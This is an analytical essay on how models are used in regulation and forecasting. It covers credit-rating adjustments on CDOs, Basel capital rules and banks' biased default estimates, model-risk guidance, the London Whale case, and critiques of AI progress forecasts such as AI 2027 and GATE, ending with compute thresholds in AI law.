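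Griffin and Tang built a simple copula simulation using a rating agency's averages for asset quality and correlation. Its estimates of how much of each CDO could be AAA had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's, so the agency's model was fairly conventional. On average, 63.4 per cent of a CDO qualified for AAA under the agency's model, but 75.5 per cent received that rating. Griffin and Tang call this difference of 12.1 percentage points the adjustment. It was positive in 84 per cent of the deals.

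The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 per cent, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth. As a result, very different pools had similar AAA shares, roughly 70 to 85 per cent.

Griffin and Tang tested several innocent explanations for the adjustments. The manager's record, insurance, back-up funding and extra collateral together explained very little, and the separate analysis of each deal's cash flows could not account for the adjustments either. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades than other CDOs, even those of the same type and year. If the committees had known something useful that the model left out, the CDOs with larger adjustments should have done at least as well as the others.

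The agency also allowed a higher chance of default for each rating than its published limit. In the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang report that 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's AA standard. The agency then began to apply the published limit to new deals but kept judging old ones by the looser limit. The looser limit added about 2.7 percentage points to the share of a deal rated AAA, less than the adjustments did. With both corrected, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been worth about 20 per cent less, or $86 billion less across the sample.

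These results compare the ratings with the agency's own model, so they don't measure how good the model was. Comparing types of CDO gives some indication.

| Assets in the CDO | Average adjustment (points of AAA) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | 10.4 | 24 |
| Company loans | 16.0 | 30 |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 | 79 |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 | 63 |

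CDOs of mortgage securities had the smallest adjustments to the model's results and the most downgrades. Before any adjustment, the model allowed about 72 per cent of their value to be rated AAA. The adjustments help to explain which CDOs did worst within each type, but not why mortgage CDOs did so much worse than CDOs of company loans. The likely reason is the model's inputs, including the correlation it assumed between defaults. The model failed on mortgages, and the people who could have corrected its results mostly made them worse.

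Griffin and Tang acknowledge that an unmeasured factor might explain the adjustments, but evidence from inside one agency points to incentives. Issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the department that rated new CDOs with the one that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The rating department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs it treated most generously were more likely to be downgraded.

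After the crisis, S&P and Moody's planned to put more weight on qualitative judgement. Griffin and Tang thought this was a mistake and wanted the agencies to publish their inputs and outputs instead. Their evidence supports their objection to undisclosed adjustments, but it is weaker as a case against judgement in general, because an analyst who distrusted the mortgage data and cut the AAA share would have improved the ratings.

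### "The formula that killed Wall Street"

In February 2009, *Wired* magazine used the phrase "the formula that killed Wall Street" to introduce an article by the journalist Felix Salmon about David X. Li, who had brought copula functions into credit modelling. The phrase implies that bankers trusted the formula blindly and that it caused the crash. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) tested this story in a paper of the same name, using 114 interviews with people in or around the market. They conducted 29 of these before the summer of 2007, and so before anyone had a reason to shift the blame.

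Of the five modellers who gave their opinion of the copula in those early interviews, four were critical, including some who had helped to develop it. One of the four called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth defended it as flexible and fast but conceded that it underestimates extreme events. Five people are a small sample, but written sources support their criticism. In *Credit Models and the Crisis*, Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) point to a warning they had published in 2006 and to a London conference that practitioners organised that year, called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas".

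The critics objected that a pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs, each with its own correlation, but traders used a single number for all of them. If the model were right, that number would reproduce the market price of every tranche of the pool. Traders instead needed a different correlation for each tranche, so they were describing the same companies with several incompatible models.

People at the banks kept using the standard model partly because their pay depended on it. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to count all the expected profit at once, in time for that year's bonus. Accountants and risk controllers would usually agree only if the valuation came from the model that everyone else used. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that a better model could lose money for years, because the rest of the market would keep setting prices with the old one. Even J.P.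 Morgan, whose team had developed the standard version, adopted it internally only after other banks had. Brigo and colleagues add that the alternatives were hard to run on a trading floor and that replacing a bank's software is slow.

But the flaw that these modellers knew about did not cause the largest losses. The modellers worked mainly on company debt, where a bank might lose a billion dollars. The losses that crippled banks came from CDOs of mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. Other departments often handled these CDOs and left most of the analysis to the rating agencies. MacKenzie once got a blank stare when he asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it used.

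The agencies had only partly adopted Li's version of the copula by then. MacKenzie and Spears put more blame on the use of default data from good years, the separation between the agencies' two groups of analysts, and the decision to treat mortgage securities much like company debt. Brigo and colleagues also say that for mortgages the problem lay "in the data rather than in the models". In one offering document they had seen, more than 2 per cent of the properties were of unknown type.

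As modellers, Brigo and colleagues have an interest in that conclusion, and it understates the model's faults. The copula reduced all the uncertainty about how mortgages default together to one parameter, and an analyst could guess its value and still get a precise-looking rating. MacKenzie and Spears are more convincing when they argue that the harm came from how organisations used the model. The modellers who had doubts were not the people rating or buying mortgage CDOs, so their doubts did not help.

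### What the law changed

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings, remove the references and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and from its money market fund rule in 2015.

In 2013, bank regulators adopted a formula to replace ratings of tranches. Its inputs include the tranche's position in the pool, the capital required for the underlying loans and the share of those loans in arrears. The resulting capital requirement is higher for pools made from other pools' tranches. The formula is still a model, and regulators chose one of its parameters by judgement, but anyone can inspect it and issuers don't pay for the result.

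The Act also aimed to make the agencies liable for erroneous ratings (Zhou and Kumar, 2012, *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies*). It removed an exemption that had protected them when issuers quoted ratings in a prospectus. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. This threatened to halt sales of new asset-backed bonds, and within days the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

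The European Union took a milder approach. A 2013 regulation requires banks, insurers and funds to assess credit risk themselves and not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings, but EU capital rules still let banks use ratings for some tranches.

Section 939A binds only federal agencies. US state insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements for many of the bonds insurers hold. The Act also does not prevent a pension fund from telling its managers to buy only investment-grade bonds.

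## Bank capital rules based on the banks' own models

The Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans instead of relying on credit ratings, and regulators would set their required capital from those estimates. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually earn a higher return when the bank uses less of it, so a bank gains when its own modellers produce low estimates of risk.

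Under the first Basel agreement (1988), a bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros it lent to a company, no matter how sound the company was. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who paid more interest though lending to them required no more capital. The Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that negotiates these agreements, wanted banks to hold more capital for riskier loans.

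### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The method that uses a bank's own estimates is called the internal ratings-based approach. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation for company loans:

1. The bank estimates p, the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
2. A formula based on the one-factor Gaussian model converts p into D, the share of such borrowers that would default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year.
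3. The bank subtracts p from D, because it should cover ordinary losses from interest and provisions.
4. It multiplies the result by the share of the loan it would lose in a default. In the simpler version of the approach, regulators fix this share, at 45 per cent for a typical unsecured loan. In the advanced version, the bank estimates it too.
5. It adjusts for the length of the loan. Basel II then added 6 per cent to the total.

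The table applies these steps to an unsecured loan of €100 to a large company, lasting two and a half years.

| Bank's estimate of p (%) | Defaults in the bad year, D (%) | Required capital (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 |

Lowering an estimated probability of default from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent cuts required capital by €3.40, while the same 0.4-point reduction from 2 to 1.6 per cent cuts it by only 60 cents. Banks therefore gain most from underestimating the risk of their safest borrowers, who default so rarely that errors are hard to detect.

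Supervisors, not banks, set the correlation between borrowers. For companies, they used default records from the main industrial countries. For household loans, they also used the amounts of capital that large banks had calculated they needed with their own models, and chose correlations that would roughly reproduce those amounts. The formula's agreement with those models is therefore no evidence that either is right.

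### A loss meant to happen once in a thousand years

The formula aims for a level of capital that a bank's losses would exceed, on average, once in a thousand years. A few decades of records aren't enough to test whether it does. Thirty years without such a loss would be only 1.3 times as likely under the official risk as under a risk ten times as high. It would take about 300 years without such a loss to reject the higher risk at the usual 5 per cent level, and records from three centuries ago would be a poor guide to banking now. Adding other banks' records helps little, because banks go through the same recessions.

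The Basel Committee partly acknowledged the problem. It chose the thousand-year standard to leave a safety margin for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model. But nobody knew how large the errors were, so nobody could tell whether the margin was big enough.

The committee also chose this type of model because it was practical to administer, and said the choice did not mean it preferred this type over others. The capital for a loan depends only on that loan, so a bank that lends entirely to one industry needs the same capital for a given loan as a bank that spreads its lending. Supervisors have to deal with that concentration separately.

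### Counting breaches in trading losses

Banks also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and other contracts they trade. Supervisors can test the models of these losses against each day's results. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss that, according to its model, it has only a stated probability of exceeding. If that probability is 1 per cent a day, losses should exceed the value-at-risk about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

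The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) turned this into a rule. Every quarter, the bank counts the breaches over the past year, and the count determines the multiplier that converts the model's output into required capital. The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone, first for an accurate model and then for one whose limit covers only 97 per cent of days.

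| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (%) | 97% model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89 | 13 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 11 | 65 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03 | 22 |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier is 3.40 for five breaches and rises to 3.50, 3.65, 3.75 and 3.85 for six, seven, eight and nine. Five breaches in 250 days mean that the limit covered 98 per cent of days. If trading results follow a bell curve, the limit would need to be about 14 per cent higher to cover 99 per cent, and 14 per cent of 3 is roughly 0.40. Real markets produce more extreme days than a bell curve, so the Basel Committee acknowledged that the correct increase might be larger.

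The committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more breaches, they would still accept the 97 per cent model more than a third of the time, although its loss limit is about a fifth too low. The count also ignores the size of each breach, so a single ruinous day leaves a bank in the green zone. The backtest covers one-day losses because a trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a clean comparison, but the capital rule used ten-day losses. Even so, a bank that underestimates its trading risk has a real chance of being penalised within a year, whereas there was no comparable penalty for underestimating the risk of bank lending.

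### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the default estimates that banks in Germany fed into the Basel formula with the defaults that followed, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that adopted the internal ratings-based approach were the largest and made about half of the loans.

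Supervisors had to approve these banks' models one portfolio at a time, and a bank had to show that it had already used each model internally for at least three years. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others whose requirements did not. It reported a default estimate for both.

| Company loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average estimate (%) | Actual defaults (%) |
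|---|---|---|
| Capital depends on the estimate | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Capital does not depend on it | 2.62 | 2.17 |

The banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. This pattern might reflect differences between borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two or more of the banks, with some loans where the estimate determined capital and some where it did not. All the banks were estimating the company's chance of default within a year, and for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined capital.

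The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest among the loans for which a lower estimate reduces required capital the most. Actual defaults were almost ten times as frequent as predicted among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, and 1.2 times as frequent among the quarter with the highest. Honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by estimate puts accidental underestimates into the lowest group. But sorting also puts accidental overestimates into the highest group, so honest mistakes alone would tend to make defaults there less frequent than predicted, and they were more frequent. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

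Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. That probably overstates the long-run shortfall, since the rules require default rates for normal conditions and the period included a severe recession. But the recession can't explain the whole gap, because the underestimates continued through the recovery and the same banks' other estimates were slightly too high.

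The models had instead been tested on how well they identified which borrowers would default, and they did this better than the banks' other models. But capital requirements depend on the size of the risk estimates, and a model can rank borrowers well even if all its estimates are too low.

How the estimates became too low is less clear. The banks did not lower their default estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched. The bias was concentrated in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

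The reported risk could also be too low without anyone cheating. Suppose three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 per cent, and the truth is 1.0. The first bank needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business, and the register then records 0.6. Interest rates are evidence that this is not the full explanation. The banks charged the same company one to two percentage points more on loans where they had reported lower risk, which suggests they knew the reported figures were too low. But that comparison rests on only 1,677 observations, with interest rates inferred from repayments. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

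After the reform, banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. They increased it most to companies with low default estimates, as regulators had intended, but the models underestimated defaults most for these companies. The largest banks also gained an advantage over small ones that could not afford the modelling. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the extra lending was worth the weaker protection against losses. They cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings.

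They also doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. A common model would stop banks from winning business with the lowest estimate, but they could still look for borrowers it rated too favourably, as bankers had done with the rating agencies' software.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with the final part of the Basel III agreement, which set higher minimums for default estimates, tightened the rules for producing them and introduced an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must now report total risk-weighted assets, the figure from which regulators calculate capital, of at least 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard rules. If the standard rules give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

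The floor limits how far low estimates can reduce a bank's capital requirement, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. It also raises the requirement for a bank whose low estimates are correct. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, large errors in part of the portfolio can fail to trigger it. In the German sample, the average risk weight was 49 per cent for loans under the banks' models and 62 per cent for their other company loans. The first figure is about 80 per cent of the second, so on this rough comparison a floor of 72.5 per cent would not have raised the requirement, even though the banks had underestimated defaults by a third.

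The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025 at 50 per cent. It is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some exemptions lasting longer. In the UK, the Bank of England has scheduled the floor to start in January 2027 and reach its full level in 2030.

American law already sets a stricter limit. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to meet the standard capital requirement as well as the modelled one, so their models can raise their required capital but not lower it below the standard amount. In March 2026, regulators proposed removing internal models for credit risk, which would make a floor on modelled credit figures unnecessary, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Banks could still model trading risk, but only with approval and if the models proved robust for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel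 III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the changes as proposals in mid-June.

### Independent validation and the London Whale

American supervisors also wrote rules about how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered every model that a bank used for its decisions. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.) It told banks to:

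- have each model validated by people who did not build or use it and had no stake in the result
- compare the model's output with what happened, including in periods that its builders had not used
- keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired
- forbid or tightly restrict the use of a model with significant faults until someone had fixed them.

A bank that lacked the data to validate a model before using it had to tell the model's users and add other safeguards. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted reviewers to have authority to force changes, because a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them.

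Nine months later, such a process failed at JPMorgan Chase. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who ran the positions in London, the London Whale. In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. The office was already preparing a new value-at-risk model, and its staff pressed the bank's independent review group to approve it quickly, which the group did at the end of the month. The office's reported risk fell by about half, which put it back within its limit, and the traders then enlarged their positions. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

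JPMorgan's internal investigation, published in January 2013, found that the reviewers had accepted very limited backtesting because the office lacked the data for more. They also knew that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average, so a rise from 4 to 5 would come out as 11 per cent instead of 22. The investigators thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility. The bank returned to its old model in May 2012, and its estimate of the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

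Osterrieder's *Model Risk Governance* describes the case as traders modifying the model to reduce reported risk. The outcome fits that description, but the bank had begun work on the new model before the January breach and had reasons to think the old one too conservative. It is easier to establish that the review failed. Under the 2011 guidance, the new model's known faults should have led to tighter limits on its use. JPMorgan's reviewers instead approved it, and because it reported lower risk, the existing risk limit no longer restrained the traders.

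On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for independent experts to challenge models and for banks to compare model output with outcomes. Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance now lists "an urgent business need" as a possible reason to use a model before validation is complete, provided that the bank explains the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. Traders who have just exceeded a risk limit are likely to think their need is urgent, so the safeguard depends on whether reviewers can refuse them.

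The new guidance covers AI models except generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that supervisors would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including these two kinds.

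## Forecasts of AI progress and the compute thresholds in AI law

Banking supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance because the technology is changing so quickly. Forecasters have built models of how fast AI will advance. The best known accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027, speed up its research, and surpass the best humans at every mental task within about a year. The systems kill almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, while in the other the company slows down in time to keep them under control.

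### From METR's tasks to a forecast

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon. Its researchers measure or estimate how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI system. The system succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate. The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes.

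Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended this trend to predict the first "superhuman coder". They meant an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Their simpler method works like this:

1. Start with a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025.
2. Choose a doubling time. METR had found 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5.
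3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.
4. Decide whether each doubling takes as long as the last (exponential growth), 10 per cent less time (superexponential) or 10 per cent more. Lifland gave these options probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent.
5. Allow for cost, speed and unreleased models, and for AI systems that speed up research along the way.
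6. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from a range.

This method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. A more elaborate method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Lifland's overall forecast, which also accounted for factors outside the models, was 2030, with an 80 per cent range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

### Infinity in 45 months

In the superexponential version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

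4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total is at most 45 months for any n, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. The table gives the time the horizon takes to reach Lifland's ten years of work (20,000 hours), before the adjustments in step 5.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
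|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 | 42 |
| 15 billionths of a second | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

In the last row, the AI system starts 60 billion times less capable on this measure than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it arrives only eight months later.

Lifland defends the idea of an infinite horizon in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. If an AI system outperforms the best human at tasks of every length, its success rate never drops below the chosen level, so its horizon has no limit. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. He also thinks that someone who can finish a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. The host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that METR times only the people who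 succeed, so a task that one person in 10,000 can do counts as a one-hour task if that person does it in an hour.

Even if Lifland is right, his argument gives no date. He told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. He set the shape mainly by his own judgment of how hard various jumps in task length would be, and gave a little weight to past data. Some newer evidence supports him for one kind of work, software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress on these tasks is already superexponential, because a system that notices its own mistakes can keep trying.

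### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Besides criticising the built-in infinity, titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had put no uncertainty on the 10 per cent reduction, one of the most influential numbers in the model. Their "exponential" version also became faster than exponential once they added the research speed-ups. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, however, estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster.

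The more elaborate method used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves for when AI systems would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It appeared to use a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code did not include that curve in the calculation. The team had also circulated a graph as the forecast's prediction, though the model had not produced it.

titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well. On one, the horizon becomes infinite by 2030, and on the other it is then a few months. The data could not distinguish them, just as three mild summers could not distinguish the town's water equation from its rival.

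Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. They conceded that the graph was misleading, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also argued that leaving out important factors for lack of data would not improve a forecast. They considered theirs the least bad model available and challenged others to produce a better one. In a revised version, which put a range on the 10 per cent figure, Lifland's medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030.

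titotal was right about the structure, and the reply hardly disputes it. Being the least bad model is a reason to consult a forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is accurate. The authors' modest claim survives better than their curve does, since several of titotal's own alternative curves also reach a superhuman coder within ten years. The dispute over shape has also outlasted the original model. In the successor that the group released in December 2025, Lifland gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90 per cent. One reader who switched it off found that the date for automated coding moved to 2042, about ten years after Lifland's median.

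### A reader in the White House

Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. In The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo. Vance added that he was worried about the subject.

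Vance's remark is good evidence that the scenario reached the top of the American government. It does not show that the forecast changed any decision, and he may have been worried before he read it.

Readers also took the title more literally than it was meant. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, and Lifland's was later. Lifland told AXRP that many people had fixed on the year 2027, and that journalists had attributed his numbers to Kokotajlo, contrary to the label beside the graphs.

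### What the authors' grading can test

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events and estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The scenario's six-month gap between American and Chinese models was about right; the group now estimates four months. The scenario wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how well American companies would protect their systems. The group called the scenario's prediction of public attention to AI its biggest error.

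The forecasters graded their own predictions and changed the list as they went. They dropped some about benchmark scores and computing power in 2025, and skipped one about a Chinese company for lack of data. They may have had good reasons, but the COVID-19 Forecast Hub avoided such choices by announcing in advance how it would score forecasts. Outsiders have measured only some of the outcomes, such as the time horizons supplied by METR, and the forecasters calculated the overall percentage themselves.

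The grade also applies to the story, which was not derived from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the team had written the timelines forecast late in the project, when moving the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. The forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

So far, even a perfect grade for the model would be little evidence about its structure. The table shows the two versions of the horizon from March 2025, again without research speed-ups.

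| Months after March 2025 | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 30 | 25 hours | 340 hours |
| 40 | 120 hours | 240 years of work |
| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

Suppose the exponential version is true, and someone grades the superexponential one after 16 months, in July 2026, when the true horizon is three hours. The superexponential curve predicted that horizon at 14 months, so progress appears to be at 88 per cent of the predicted speed. That is within the range the group reported, even though the curve has the wrong shape and will be wrong by a factor of several thousand two years later.

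The grading counts against forecasters who expected AI progress to stall in 2025. It also gives some support to the authors' judgement, as distinct from their equations. The model's output for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland forecast 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

### From time horizons to coding speed

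METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest systems. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, the longest horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was about 14 hours, and Filan described METR's set of tasks as close to saturated. In its August update, the AI Futures Project added two other indicators, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", and gave the most weight to uplift. An uplift of 2 means that a company's engineers work twice as fast with AI.

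In the simple version of the new method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the company's programmers. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This method avoids the built-in infinity, but the starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4.

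| Current uplift | Months until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and they all use the same projections of computing power. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Agreement between the three methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

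### GATE and its inputs

Other modellers start from computing power and ask what AI will do to the economy. *GATE* (2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, describes an integrated assessment model, the same type of model that economists use to price carbon emissions. It has three parts:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
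2. As effective compute grows, AI systems can take over a larger share of the tasks that people do.
3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of present and future consumption. According to *Announcing GATE*, economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent, or 6 to 60 per cent a year.

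Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that the model has more than forty parameters. They cover both current conditions and technology that nobody has built.

| Input | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | World Bank data |
| Labour force | 3.6 billion | 3.4–3.8 billion | World Bank data |
| Chip operations per dollar per year | 10^18 | 10^17–10^19 | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
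| Training compute to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^33–10^41 | Comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Largest possible gain in algorithmic efficiency | 10^4 | 50–10^8 | Rough arguments |

The range for world output spans 10 per cent, whereas the range for the compute needed to automate everything spans a factor of 100 million. The largest training run in the model's starting year used 5 × 10^25 operations. *GATE* cites trends in which training compute grows about 3.2-fold a year and algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If both continued, effective compute, which combines the two, would reach the bottom of the compute range in about 8 years, the default value in 12 and the top in 17 or more.

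The limit on algorithmic efficiency is even less certain. Epoch's researchers estimated a possible gain of 10^10 from an argument about image recognition and 10^12 from a comparison with the human brain, and they judged from past progress that another 10^4 was more likely than not. They call the parameter "highly speculative", and their paper gives its default as 10^4 in one place and 10^5 in another.

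A third weakly supported input, ρ, measures how far unautomated tasks hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while people keep doing the others as before. Total labour input then rises by a factor of (2/3)^(1/ρ), which is 1.9 at the default ρ of −0.65 and ranges from 1.1 at the permitted minimum of −5 to 7.6 at the maximum of −0.2. The default comes from studies of how machinery, a different technology from AI, substituted for workers in the past.

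Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called the model an impressive achievement but warned that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changes over time. For example, AI systems that now do routine work for experienced staff might later replace or supervise them. The warning matters because Epoch AI recommends GATE mainly for qualitative conclusions. Epoch AI tells users that the results are conditional and are not its own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

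The model has nevertheless influenced the people who built it. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, staff write that they were surprised by how quickly and consistently explosive growth appeared, and that they now find large accelerations more plausible. But the result follows from the assumption that companies can add AI workers far faster than the human population can grow, so it is not evidence that the assumption is true. *GATE* suggests a way to start testing such models long before full automation. A version with markets instead of a planner would predict wages and interest rates, which researchers could compare with real ones.

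### Training compute as a legal line

Legislators also use training compute to judge what an AI system might be able to do. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both state laws impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

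Compute has several advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It is a single number, and it has risen along with capability for years. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about a month to reach 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

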